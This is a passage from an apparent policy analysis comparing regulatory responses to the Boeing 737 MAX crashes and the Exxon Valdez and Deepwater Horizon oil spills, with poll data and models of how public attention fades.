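Boeing announced the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher than those on earlier 737s, and this tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors so that pilots would need little new training. It therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

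Divakaruni and Navarro (2025) explain in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor is a vane that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the vane failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and do so again each time the pilots pulled it up. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, but it had left MCAS out of their manual. On both flights a faulty reading set off several alarms at once, and the crews lost control.

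The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, and federal law lets it delegate some of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer chooses and manages employees who approve designs on the agency's behalf. About 80 organisations held this authority by 2015, according to an audit by the Transportation Department's internal watchdog (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2015). Just over 40 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's programme.

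Delegation is defensible because a company's engineers usually know an aircraft better than any inspector could, and because flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated more. But the engineers who approve a company's work also depend on that company for their careers. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the main causes identified by congressional investigators, alongside production pressure and a culture of concealment.

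The FAA also did not know enough about what it was approving. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful late in development, and some officials responsible for pilot training never learned of the change. The inspector general found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash, according to the FAA's (2022) plan for addressing his criticisms.

In a law signed on 5 October 2018, twenty-four days before the Lion Air crash, Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate more certification work.

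### Why the FAA did not ground the aircraft after the first crash

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to their flight manuals for dealing with a faulty sensor. The order did not mention MCAS. Boeing started rewriting the software, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. In December the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about fifteen fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades, or roughly one every two or three years. The FAA judged that the new instructions would reduce the risk enough until the software was ready, but the next crash came about three months after the analysts' estimate.

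The Lion Air crash also had explanations that did not involve Boeing. Indonesian airlines had a poor safety record, mechanics had fitted a badly calibrated sensor, and a different crew had survived the same malfunction on the same aircraft the day before. These explanations were much less convincing after the second crash, because Ethiopian Airlines had a good reputation, its aircraft was four months old, and its pilots had received the new instructions. Kingdon's interviewees had likewise begun to mention air safety only after two crashes close together.

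China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying it saw no basis for doing so. The FAA grounded the plane on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage linked the two flights. Most American fliers thought the FAA should have acted sooner, according to YouGov's *A majority (56%) believe that flying these days is “very safe”*.

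### What passengers told pollsters

Few Americans seem to have followed the crashes closely. Kahn and Rucinski (2019), in *Fears of flying Boeing’s 737 MAX won’t get in way of price*, reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 2,008 adults in May 2019. About half said they were familiar with the crashes, and 43 per cent could identify the MAX as the aircraft involved. Asked what mattered most in buying a plane ticket, 57 per cent chose price and 3 per cent chose the aircraft's maker or model. The travel site Kayak added a filter for aircraft models after the second crash, and its chief executive said use of the filter had gone flat as the news died down.

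Surveys specifically about the MAX gave Boeing much more reason to worry. Travel Market Report's *Many Consumers Don’t Want to Fly the 737 Max When it Returns* described a 2019 study by the consultancy Atmosphere Research, in which only 14 per cent of consumers "would definitely" fly the MAX within six months of its return. More than two in five said they would pay more or accept a less convenient flight to avoid it, though Atmosphere expected far fewer to do so. CBS News' *Americans who know of Boeing's 737 Max don't want to fly* reported a Bank of America survey of 2,135 people in December 2019. Only 20 per cent of those who had heard of the MAX considered it safe and would fly on it straight away, and about half the sample had not heard of the controversy.

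In a series of surveys by the psychologist Stephen Rice, the share of people willing to fly the MAX rose from 32 to 46 per cent in the six months to September 2019, while the share who were fairly negative stayed at 48 per cent. The gain apparently came from people who had been undecided.

Just before the aircraft returned to service, Ipsos (2020) asked 1,005 adults how likely they would be to fly in a MAX "right now", and then how likely "once it has been flying for 6 months or more".

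| Answer | Right now | After six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 10% | 13% |
| Somewhat likely | 16% | 24% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 14% | 13% |
| Not very likely | 43% | 32% |
| Not sure | 17% | 18% |

News reports overstated fear of the aircraft when they added the two negative answers and said that 57 per cent would probably avoid it. The poll took place on 8 and 9 December 2020, when many people were not flying at all because of the pandemic, and 44 per cent of the sample never flew for personal reasons even before it. Someone who did not plan to fly that winter could truthfully answer "not very likely". The pollsters had also just asked respondents about the two crashes. When asked earlier about their confidence in the MAX, 31 per cent had at least a little, 25 per cent had not a lot or none, and 44 per cent were unsure.

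### What passengers did after the DC-10 crashes

The best measurements of avoidance come from an older aircraft, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. The FAA grounded the model for 37 days. In *After the Crash*, Barnett and Lofaso (1983) used airlines' market shares to estimate how many travellers had switched to other aircraft, correcting for other possible causes of changes in the shares. They compared the period before the crash with a period six to nine months after it and found no detectable resistance to the DC-10. They did not measure avoidance in the first few months.

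In July 1989 a DC-10 lost its hydraulic controls and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 of the 296 people on board. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examined reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 chose another aircraft. Within two months, bookings were back to within 10 per cent of the expected level, so avoidance was halving roughly every month. The airlines apparently did not cut fares on DC-10 flights to win people back.

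The FAA left the DC-10 in service this time, so passengers could avoid it while their fear was fresh. They could not make that choice with the MAX, which was grounded for the whole period in which the DC-10 evidence suggests they would have avoided it. Passengers could not book the MAX again until 21 months after the second crash.

### What passengers did when the MAX returned

In a master's thesis at MIT, *A Statistical Analysis of the Potential Impact of Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*, Zhang (2020) looked for signs that passengers were avoiding the MAX before it returned to service. At the time, American Airlines planned to use the MAX on five of its twelve daily flights from Miami to New York from 18 August 2020. On 1 March, before the pandemic had reduced bookings much, Zhang used the airline's online seat maps to count the occupied seats on flights in the two weeks before and after the planned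 switch. The five flights averaged 29.6 occupied seats before the switch and 29.0 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Their share of the route's bookings fell from 51.4 to 50.1 per cent, which could also be chance.

After adjusting for departure time, day of the week and price, Zhang estimated that MAX flights had 1.7 fewer occupied seats, or about 6 per cent fewer, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Zhang found no sign of avoidance on a second route, from Calgary to Toronto, but collected the data in mid-April, when many flights had no bookings. The thesis leaves open the possibility that some passengers avoided the MAX, but it makes the avoidance suggested by the surveys look very unlikely, at least among people who book a Miami flight five months ahead. Some of them may not have noticed which aircraft they were booking.

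Evidence from the actual return is more limited. Skift (2021) reported that all but one of American's first fourteen MAX flights were more than 90 per cent full, although the airline had filled only about 65 per cent of its seats in the first nine months of 2020. The flights were over the New Year holiday, and officials and aviation enthusiasts took some of the seats on the first day. Skift's count also looks slightly too high, because Associated Press' *Boeing 737 Max flies again* (2020) gives 87 and 151 passengers for the first two flights on an aircraft with 172 seats, so neither was 90 per cent full.

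In Brazil, Gol brought the MAX back on 9 December 2020. *Boeing 737 Max fears have not affected bookings* (Calder, 2021) reported that Gol filled 81 per cent of its seats that month, one percentage point lower than a year earlier. But Gol was operating about a third fewer flights, and the figure included its older 737s. Calder also noted that people who flew during the pandemic may have been less worried about risk than most. Eight months after the MAX returned to service in the United States, *The 737 Max Is Back* (Russell and Unnikrishnan, 2021) found that most passengers did not know they were on a MAX and did not seem to care if they did.

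Fares are also a poor guide to how passengers felt. Divakaruni and Navarro found that Southwest's fares rose by about $4, or 1.7 per cent, on routes where it had used the MAX, but they rose because the grounding reduced the number of seats.

In INFORMS's *When Boeing's 737 MAX Returns to the Skies* (2020), the statistician Arnold Barnett, who worked on both DC-10 studies, had predicted a full recovery. He recalled that in 2017, after security officers dragged a passenger off a United Airlines flight, 44 per cent of people aware of the incident told pollsters they would pay 30 per cent more and change planes to avoid United, but the boycott was too small to detect. He also cited cases in which demand did fall. Southwest estimated that it lost $100 million in revenue after an engine failure killed one passenger in 2018, and American air traffic was still 9 per cent lower in August 2002 than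 a year earlier, before the attacks of 11 September. Barnett thought the MAX was different because passengers would believe that experts had fixed it.

He seems to have been right, but he also supervised Zhang's thesis, which means much of the evidence for quick recovery comes from him and his colleagues. Airlines' orders are some independent evidence. Cancellations of the MAX exceeded new orders in 2019 and 2020, but Boeing took net orders for 375 in 2021, 561 in 2022 and 883 in 2023. Airlines are unlikely to have ordered so many if a large share of their customers were refusing to board.

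### The certification law of December 2020

Passengers' fears had little influence on how Congress changed the law. The main impetus was an eighteen-month investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose chairman, Peter DeFazio, had also requested the inspector general's 2015 audit of delegation. In *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Relatives of the dead lobbied throughout.

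The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act kept delegation but put it under closer control. Its main provisions were these:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer selects to act on its behalf, and the manufacturer may not put undue pressure on them.
- The agency may not delegate the approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.
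- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the aircraft's controls without a command from the pilot.
- Manufacturers must run a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing hazards, and their employees gain protection if they report violations.
- Independent experts must review the safety culture of manufacturers that hold delegated authority.
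- From two years after the act, the FAA may not certify a new airliner unless its cockpit alerting system ranks warnings by urgency and helps pilots decide which to deal with first.

The House passed its version by voice vote on 17 November 2020, the day before the FAA lifted the grounding. With little time left in the session, negotiators put the agreed text into a spending package of about $2.3 trillion that also contained pandemic relief. Anyone who objected to the aviation provisions would have had to vote against the relief money and risk a government shutdown. President Trump signed the package on 27 December, 21 months after the second crash.

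Attention had faded by then, and the pandemic dominated the news. Kahn and Rucinski (2020), in *U.S. fliers less familiar with Boeing 737 MAX crashes two years on*, reported that 39 per cent of adults were familiar with the crashes that month, down from about half in May 2019. If the act lasts, it is therefore evidence against a strict version of the claim about timing. It fits the looser version, since the committee had begun work in the month of the second crash. The grounding probably helped too. While it lasted, Boeing and the airlines needed a decision from the FAA, and members of Congress had a reason to keep asking how the FAA would make it.

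### The cockpit-alerting deadline

Boeing had assumed that the FAA would certify the last two versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10, before the alerting provision's deadline of 27 December 2022. By that autumn it was clear that neither version would be ready, and the MAX still used a cockpit alerting design inherited from older 737s. Boeing said it might have to cancel the MAX 10, and argued that pilots who moved between versions of the MAX would be safer if all the cockpits worked the same way. Relatives of the victims and the union that represents American Airlines' pilots opposed any extension of the deadline.

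Congress removed the deadline for aircraft whose makers had applied for certification before the 2020 act in another year-end spending bill. President Biden signed the bill on 29 December 2022, two days after the deadline had passed. In exchange, every MAX would need an extra means of checking the angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Both would have helped the crews of the two lost aircraft. Existing aircraft must be modified within three years after the FAA certifies the MAX 10, which it had not done by the end of 2025.

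Congress replaced the requirement that would have cost Boeing most with a cheaper one that, unlike the original, also covers aircraft already in service, so calling the change a repeal would be too simple. The episode resembles Downs's third stage. In 2020 few legislators paid much attention to what the deadline would cost, but by late 2022 Boeing could name the aircraft, orders and jobs at risk.

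### What the FAA has carried out

The FAA acted more slowly than Congress had asked and did not name the expert panel until January 2023. In February 2024 the panel issued 53 recommendations and reported a disconnect between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. The rule requiring manufacturers to have safety management systems became final in April 2024 and gave them until 2027 to comply.

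In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's methods for identifying and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective, and made sixteen recommendations. The inspector general has also told the FAA to revise an internal order that assigns staff duties inconsistent with the limits in the 2020 act, and the government's audit database lists that recommendation as open. The act did not guarantee quick change at the agency, and much of the work took place after another accident had put Boeing back in the news.

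### The door-plug failure of January 2024

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet, a few minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, fills the space where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing, according to Scripps News. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair and had not put the bolts back.

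The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. In 2018 it had left the MAX flying after a crash that killed 189 people, so it had plainly become quicker to ground aircraft, although this time the cause was also easier to see and inspectors could check for it in a few hours. The aircraft returned to service after about three weeks.

Some measures showed alarm and others did not. Kayak reported a fifteenfold increase in people looking to filter out the MAX, according to AVweb's *Booking Tool Allows Passengers To Opt Out Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*. Statista (2024) cites a Morning Consult survey in which net trust in Boeing fell by 14 points. In a poll for Newsweek, three in four millennials said that Boeing's recent safety lapses had made them more worried about flying. However, describing a series of lapses and then asking people whether they are worried encourages that answer.

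In an AP-NORC poll after the accident, about seven in ten adults called air travel very or somewhat safe, the Southeast Missourian reported, but only about two in ten had a great deal of confidence that airlines maintained their planes properly. The share who called air travel safe was 64 per cent in February 2025, shortly after a collision over Washington killed 67 people, according to the Associated Press (2025).

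Airlines lost the use of their aircraft, but there is little sign that they lost passengers. Alaska Air Group (2024) reported record first-quarter revenue of $2.2 billion and received $162 million in compensation from Boeing. According to Fortune (2024), United blamed its entire $124 million loss for the quarter on the grounding but still did better than investors had expected. In a CNN feature about people who refuse to fly on the MAX, republished by AccuWeather, Boeing said the plane was carrying 700,000 passengers a day.

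### The production cap and Boeing's inspection powers

On 24 January 2024, the FAA approved the inspections that would return the MAX 9 to service. The same day, it used its existing powers to limit Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month. For more than a year the cap had little direct effect, because Boeing was building fewer than that while it dealt with quality problems and a strike of more than seven weeks. Deliveries fell from 387 in 2023 to 260 in 2024. Boeing reached 38 a month around May 2025, and in October the FAA raised the limit to 42.

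Another restriction lasted much longer. Each airliner needs a certificate stating that it is safe to fly before it can enter service. The FAA had let Boeing's employees issue these certificates, but it took over the task for the MAX in November 2019 and kept it for almost six years, long after passengers had stopped asking about the aircraft. From 29 September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue the certificates for some MAXs again, with the company and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. No statute had required the 2019 change, but the FAA had to decide to reverse it, and the door-plug failure gave the agency a good reason to wait.

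The restriction lasted, but it did not catch every defect. The FAA was certifying every new MAX when Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023. Its inspectors did not discover that bolts were missing from an area hidden behind the cabin wall.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by concealing how MCAS worked. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and improved its compliance. The door plug blew out two days before the agreement's three years ended. In May 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July the company agreed to plead guilty.

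A federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of how the government proposed to choose an independent monitor. Under a new administration, the department abandoned the plea and in May 2025 agreed not to prosecute. Boeing promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the victims' families, and to hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that the agreement did not secure the accountability the public needed but that he lacked the authority to refuse. Some of the families appealed. A jury had acquitted the only person prosecutors charged, a former Boeing test pilot, in 2022.

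Boeing has kept selling the aircraft despite the penalties. By October 2026 it had delivered 395 MAXs that year, more than in all of 2023, and taken net orders for another 540.

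## Two oil spills, Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

The United States had two large oil spills 21 years apart, and Congress passed a major safety law only after the smaller one. On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. The government estimated that about 5 million barrels escaped from BP's well on the seabed before engineers capped it 87 days later.

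### The deadlock before 1989

A House committee first held hearings on a general oil-spill liability law in 1975 and approved a bill in that Congress and every later one, but none became law. Under the rules at the time, a tanker's owner usually owed at most $150 per gross ton towards a federal clean-up. An 1851 act also let shipowners limit many other claims to the ship's value after the accident.

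Almost everyone agreed that these limits were too low. The main dispute was over whether a federal law should override state laws, some of which set no limit. Shipping and oil companies wanted a single national standard, and the House bills tended to give them one. Senators from coastal states, including George Mitchell of Maine, refused to let Congress take away a power their states already had.

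According to a legislative timeline by NOAA, the federal ocean agency, Walter Jones of North Carolina introduced the House bill, H.R. 1465, on 16 March 1989, eight days before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. Mitchell introduced his Senate bill on 4 April.

### How the Oil Pollution Act passed

The Senate passed its bill in August 1989 and the House followed in November. The Los Angeles Times article *House Votes to Let States Enact Strict Oil Spill Laws* reported that most of the House's day-long debate was about state laws. Supporters of a single national standard argued that it would speed up the response to the next disaster, but they lost. The spill had made it hard to vote for protecting oil companies from Alaska's laws.

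Even then the bill stalled for months while negotiators tried to reconcile the House and Senate versions. In June 1990, Crow (1990) wrote in the *Oil & Gas Journal* article *Watching Washington Fresh Spills May Prod Lawmakers* that recent tanker accidents off New York and Galveston might push Congress to act. The negotiators agreed on a text on 26 July, both houses passed it unanimously, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August, almost seventeen months after the spill.

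Other spills besides the *Exxon Valdez* helped bring about the law. Moorman and Stone's *Introducing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990* attributes the unanimous votes partly to three spills that happened within a single 24-hour period in June 1989. The act became law seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, which is late for a law that relies on alarm, but new spills kept reviving attention. The act is therefore poor evidence that Congress will legislate after attention has gone.

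### What the act requires

The act raised the liability limit for large tankers to $1,200 per gross ton or $10 million, whichever is greater, according to Environment Hawai'i's *Congress Gets Tough On Spillers*. The new rate per ton was eight times the old one. The *Exxon Valdez* measured about 95,000 gross tons, so its limit would have been roughly $114 million, while the first two years of the clean-up cost more than $2 billion. The limit does not apply if the spill results from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules, and states kept the right to demand more than the federal limit.

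The act also authorised spending from a trust fund that Congress had created in 1986 but never allowed anyone to use. The fund, of up to $1 billion, was paid for by a tax on oil and covered clean-up and damages when the polluter could not or would not pay. The act required tanker operators to prepare plans for a worst-case spill, and it set up industry-funded citizens' councils in Alaska to monitor the oil terminals. The Environmental and Energy Study Institute's *1990 Oil Spill Bill* (1990) also lists drug and alcohol testing for ships' crews and a temporary block on drilling off North Carolina.

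Tankers now needed double hulls, in which a second layer of steel separates the cargo tanks from the sea. New ships had to comply straight away. Existing single-hulled tankers had to leave American waters between 1995 and 2010, depending on age and size, with some exceptions until 2015.

The double-hull deadlines held, even though they extended twenty years ahead. By contrast, Sweden abandoned its 2010 date for closing its last reactor, and Congress removed the cockpit-alerting deadline for the 737 MAX within two years of setting it. The double-hull deadlines probably lasted because owners could meet them by replacing old ships roughly when those ships would have worn out anyway. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization also adopted a similar standard for most of the world's tankers, so owners had little to gain from fighting the American one.

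### The moratorium and the bill of 2010

On 27 May 2010, five weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion, President Obama announced a six-month moratorium on deep-water drilling, which stopped work on 33 exploratory wells. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked it on 22 June, finding that the government had not justified such a broad halt. The Interior Department issued a revised moratorium in July and lifted it on 12 October, seven weeks early. About five months after the spill, 58 per cent of Americans still supported the ban, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Rowell's *Deep-water drilling will continue because that's where the oil is*, a post for a group that campaigns against oil.

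Even after the moratorium ended, the department approved no deep-water wells of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011, because companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout on the seabed.

On 30 July 2010 the House passed a bill by 209 votes to 193. It would have set new safety standards, divided the offshore regulator by statute, and removed the Oil Pollution Act's $75 million limit on the damages a company had to pay, beyond clean-up costs, for a spill from an offshore well. BP had said it would not rely on the limit, but another company might. On 3 August the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed a vote on the Senate's version because he did not have enough support, and the Senate never passed it.

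Fading attention does not explain this failure. According to Pew Research Center's *5 facts about the BP oil spill* (2015), 59 per cent of adults were following the spill very closely in the week that ended on 25 July, five days before the House vote. The public had followed it more closely than any other story in 13 of the previous 14 weeks. But the share who thought there was too much coverage had risen from 14 to 31 per cent in two months.

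Congress passed a law about the Deepwater Horizon spill in July 2012, as part of a must-pass transport bill. The RESTORE Act sent 80 per cent of the civil fines under the Clean Water Act to restoration and economic projects in the five Gulf states. It imposed no restrictions, and it gave senators from both parties money for their home states, more than $5 billion in total.

### Opinion on offshore drilling

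*Those Aware of Fracking Favor Its Use* (2012) gives the results of telephone polls in which the Pew Research Center repeatedly asked Americans whether they favoured allowing more offshore oil and gas drilling in US waters.

| Poll | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 63% | 31% |
| May 2010 | 54% | 38% |
| June 2010 | 44% | 52% |
| October 2010 | 51% | 41% |
| March 2011 | 57% | 37% |
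| November 2011 | 58% | 35% |
| March 2012 | 65% | 31% |

Support for offshore drilling fell by 19 points in four months. It regained 7 of those points by October, 13 by the following March, and all 19 within 21 months of the low point. YouGov's *One Year After the BP Oil Spill, Americans Are Ready to Drill* (2011) shows almost the same pattern, with support falling from 62 per cent before the spill to 44 per cent in June 2010, then recovering to 57 per cent a year after the explosion. By then, 64 per cent regarded the spill as an unusual accident that they did not expect to see often.

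Forgetting only partly explains why support for drilling recovered. American petrol prices rose by more than a dollar a gallon between June 2010 and March 2012. Gallup's *U.S. Oil Drilling Gains Favor With Americans* (2011) reported that the share of people who worried a great deal about the availability and cost of energy rose from 38 to 46 per cent in the year to March 2011, while unrest in the Middle East pushed up the price of oil. If petrol had stayed cheap, support might have recovered more slowly.

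The parties also moved further apart, which the national average does not show. In February 2010, before the spill, 74 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats favoured more drilling, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama's Ratings Little Affected by Recent Turmoil*. Republican support dropped to 63 per cent in June, then rose to 89 per cent by March 2012. Democratic support had recovered only to 50 per cent by then, so the gap between the parties had almost doubled, from 20 points to 39.

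In the June 2010 survey, 81 per cent agreed that the country needed stricter environmental laws, but only 49 per cent thought people should be willing to pay higher prices to protect the environment. The second figure was about the same as a year before the spill. This reluctance to pay looks like Downs's third stage, although the oil was still flowing.

Support later fell again without a major spill. In January 2018, the Trump administration proposed opening about 90 per cent of the nation's offshore reserves. Support for more offshore drilling that month was 42 per cent, slightly lower than at the height of the 2010 disaster, according to Pew Research Center's *More Americans oppose than favor increased offshore drilling* (2018). In California, support for more drilling off the state's coast fell from 51 per cent in 2009 to 25 per cent in 2017, according to PPIC, a research institute that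 asks the question every July. By spring 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) found that 48 per cent of Americans favoured more offshore drilling and 50 per cent opposed it, but that survey was mostly online, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the telephone polls. A politician's proposal seems able to change opinion on drilling about as much as an accident does.

### Why Congress acted in 1990 but not in 2010

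By 1989, after fourteen years of hearings, negotiators in Congress had one large dispute left, and most of the industry wanted some federal law. In 2010 the parties disagreed about whether to raise the cost of drilling at all. This difference mattered more than whether Congress had a bill ready, which is the usual explanation for the different outcomes. Having a bill ready clearly helped in 1989, as Kingdon's theory predicts, but the bill that the House passed in July 2010 also predated its spill. Nick Rahall of West Virginia had introduced it in September 2009 to reform energy leasing, and the House added most of the safety and liability provisions after the explosion.

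Visible damage explains very little. Both spills produced pictures of oiled birds, and in 2010 a seabed camera also broadcast the leak live for weeks. Using material that included press statements from the White House and five companies, Hoffbauer and Ramos (2014), in *Social and Political Convergence on Environmental Events*, found that political actors' convergence on the BP spill followed cycles of time and was unrelated to how visual the event was.

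Polarisation fits the evidence better. Mulkern, writing for the news service Greenwire in 2010, recalled that Democrats, Republicans, industry and environmental groups had agreed in 1989 that the country needed a law. Twenty years later, nearly every House Republican voted against the bill. Pew's polls show a similar change among voters. In 1992, 93 per cent of Democrats and 86 per cent of Republicans wanted stricter environmental laws, but by June 2010 the figures were 95 and 69 per cent. Democrats held 59 Senate seats in the summer of 2010 and needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they could not pass a bill alone.

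The congressional calendar probably mattered as much, though it gets less attention. A bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced in the next one. The *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in the third month of a Congress, so there was time to pass the Oil Pollution Act even though it took seventeen months. The *Deepwater Horizon* exploded in the sixteenth month. At the same pace, a law on offshore drilling would have reached the president in September 2011, after Republicans had won control of the House. Elections themselves do not seem to be the obstacle, since Bush signed the 1990 act less than three months before the midterms.

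Alaska and Louisiana, the two states that depended most on the oil industry, also had different interests. Oil provided most of Alaska's public revenue in 1989, but the act put its costs on shipowners and did not restrict Alaskan production. The spill did stop a plan to open the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge to drilling, which a Senate committee had approved earlier in the month of the spill. In 2010 the obvious restriction was on drilling, and Louisiana stood to lose jobs from it while oil was still washing into its marshes. About 11,000 people attended a rally against the moratorium in Lafayette that July. Louisiana's Democratic senator, Mary Landrieu, blocked Obama's nominee for budget director for weeks to get drilling restarted. In Gallup's poll of March 2011, support for offshore drilling was highest in the South, at 74 per cent.

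The 1990 act may itself have made a new law seem less urgent, because it already made BP responsible for the clean-up. In June 2010 the company also agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. A policy window can close when someone is visibly paying. Two cases are too few to separate all these causes, but having a bill ready was evidently not enough to get a new law passed.

### Reform through the regulator

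The Interior Department could reorganise itself without waiting for Congress. Its Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties and policed their safety, and the reviews after the explosion found that safety had come last. In May 2010 the interior secretary ordered the agency to be split up. By October 2011 one bureau handled leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) handled safety, and a separate office collected the money.

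The department also issued emergency requirements for well design and safety management in 2010, but its main rule took until 29 April 2016. The well-control rule covered the design and cementing of wells, the monitoring of drilling, and blowout preventers, the stacks of valves on the seabed that should seal a well when oil and gas surge up it. BP's had failed. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* traces what happened next:

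- In May 2019, under President Trump, BSEE loosened the rule, after reports that it had already granted 1,700 waivers.
- In August 2023, under President Biden, it tightened some of the provisions again.
- In February 2026, under Trump again, it proposed giving companies 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. Companies would also no longer have to submit the qualifications of their independent inspectors for review.

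The latest proposal is mild, given that a 2025 order from the interior secretary called for the "suspension, revision, or rescission" of the 2023 rule, according to BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025). Comments closed in March, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final version. Even in 2019, BSEE left about four-fifths of the provisions unchanged, by its own count. The rule has therefore lasted ten years, though weakened. The government adopted it six years after the explosion, which counts against a strict reading of the claim about timing. The delay fits the looser reading, because the department had started on the problem in 2010 and the final rule absorbed some of its earlier guidance.

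The split of the regulator was less durable. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work, and that the disaster came mainly from companies' operational failures rather than the old agency's structure. Revenue collection stays separate and the safety rules remain in force. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists objected to the reversal of a key reform. Some members of Congress seemed unaware of the plan when it came up in April, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article on Representative Jared Huffman's website.

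An interior secretary divided the agency by order within a month of the explosion. Sixteen years later Secretary Burgum recombined most of it, also by order. He would have needed a vote in Congress to do so if the House bill of 2010 had become law.

Other lessons from the spill have not become binding rules. The 1990 act requires offshore operators to have spill response plans, and the detailed regulations date from 1997. BSEE began updating them soon after it was created in 2011. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a November 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that a proposal to add the lessons of *Deepwater Horizon* was still stalled inside the department that May.

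## How fast alarm fades, and how it is measured

Passengers went back to the DC-10 within about two months of the Sioux City crash. Support for offshore drilling took almost two years to recover from the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, and in Japan opponents of restarting reactors outnumbered supporters for nearly twelve years after Fukushima. These times may differ because of the measures used as well as the disasters themselves, since the first is based on what passengers did and the other two on public opinion.

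The choice of measure matters for the claim about timing, because it can move the date when attention "faded" by a year or more.

### Half-lives

The simplest description of fading is an exponential curve, in which a reaction loses the same fraction of what remains in every equal stretch of time. If A₀ is the size of the reaction at its peak and t is the time since then, the size at time t is

A(t) = A₀ × exp(−λt)

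where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and λ is the rate of decay. The half-life is ln 2 ÷ λ, or about 0.69 ÷ λ. A rate of 0.1 a day gives a half-life of about seven days, so half the reaction remains after one week, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. The reaction has to be counted from the ordinary level, since newspapers mention oil spills even in quiet years.

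A large disaster can hold public attention much longer than a small one even if attention to both fades at the same rate, because it starts from a higher peak. Suppose one accident draws ten times as much attention as another at its peak, and attention to both declines with the same half-life. Attention to the larger accident will take 3.3 half-lives longer to fall to any given level. That is about a week if the half-life is two days, and more than six months if it is two months.

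### Page views and web searches

Wikipedia publishes daily counts of how often people open each article. In *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016) tracked views of articles on 206 air accidents in the English edition and 80 in the Spanish edition for 50 days after the first peak. They plotted the logarithm of daily views, which turns an exponential decline into a straight line, and fitted three lines to each accident, one for each phase. The first and steepest phase usually ended within three to ten days.

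The number of deaths affected how many people looked, but not how quickly they stopped. In the English edition, peak views rose with the death toll only above about 40 deaths. An accident to a North American airline drew nearly 50 times as many views as one to an African airline with the same number of deaths. Yet neither the speed nor the length of the first decline depended on the toll. (The half-lives in the paper need a correction. García-Gavilanes and colleagues calculated them as one divided by the slope, which, with natural logarithms, is the time views take to fall to 37 per cent. True half-lives are about 30 per cent shorter.)

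Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, found that interest faded at much the same speed after earthquakes, air accidents, mass murders, terrorist attacks and the deaths of famous people. They assumed two groups of readers, one that loses interest exponentially and one that loses it much more slowly. The fast group's interest decayed at a rate of about 0.4 a day in every category, a half-life of 1.5 to 1.8 days. The slow group dominated from day 10 or 11.

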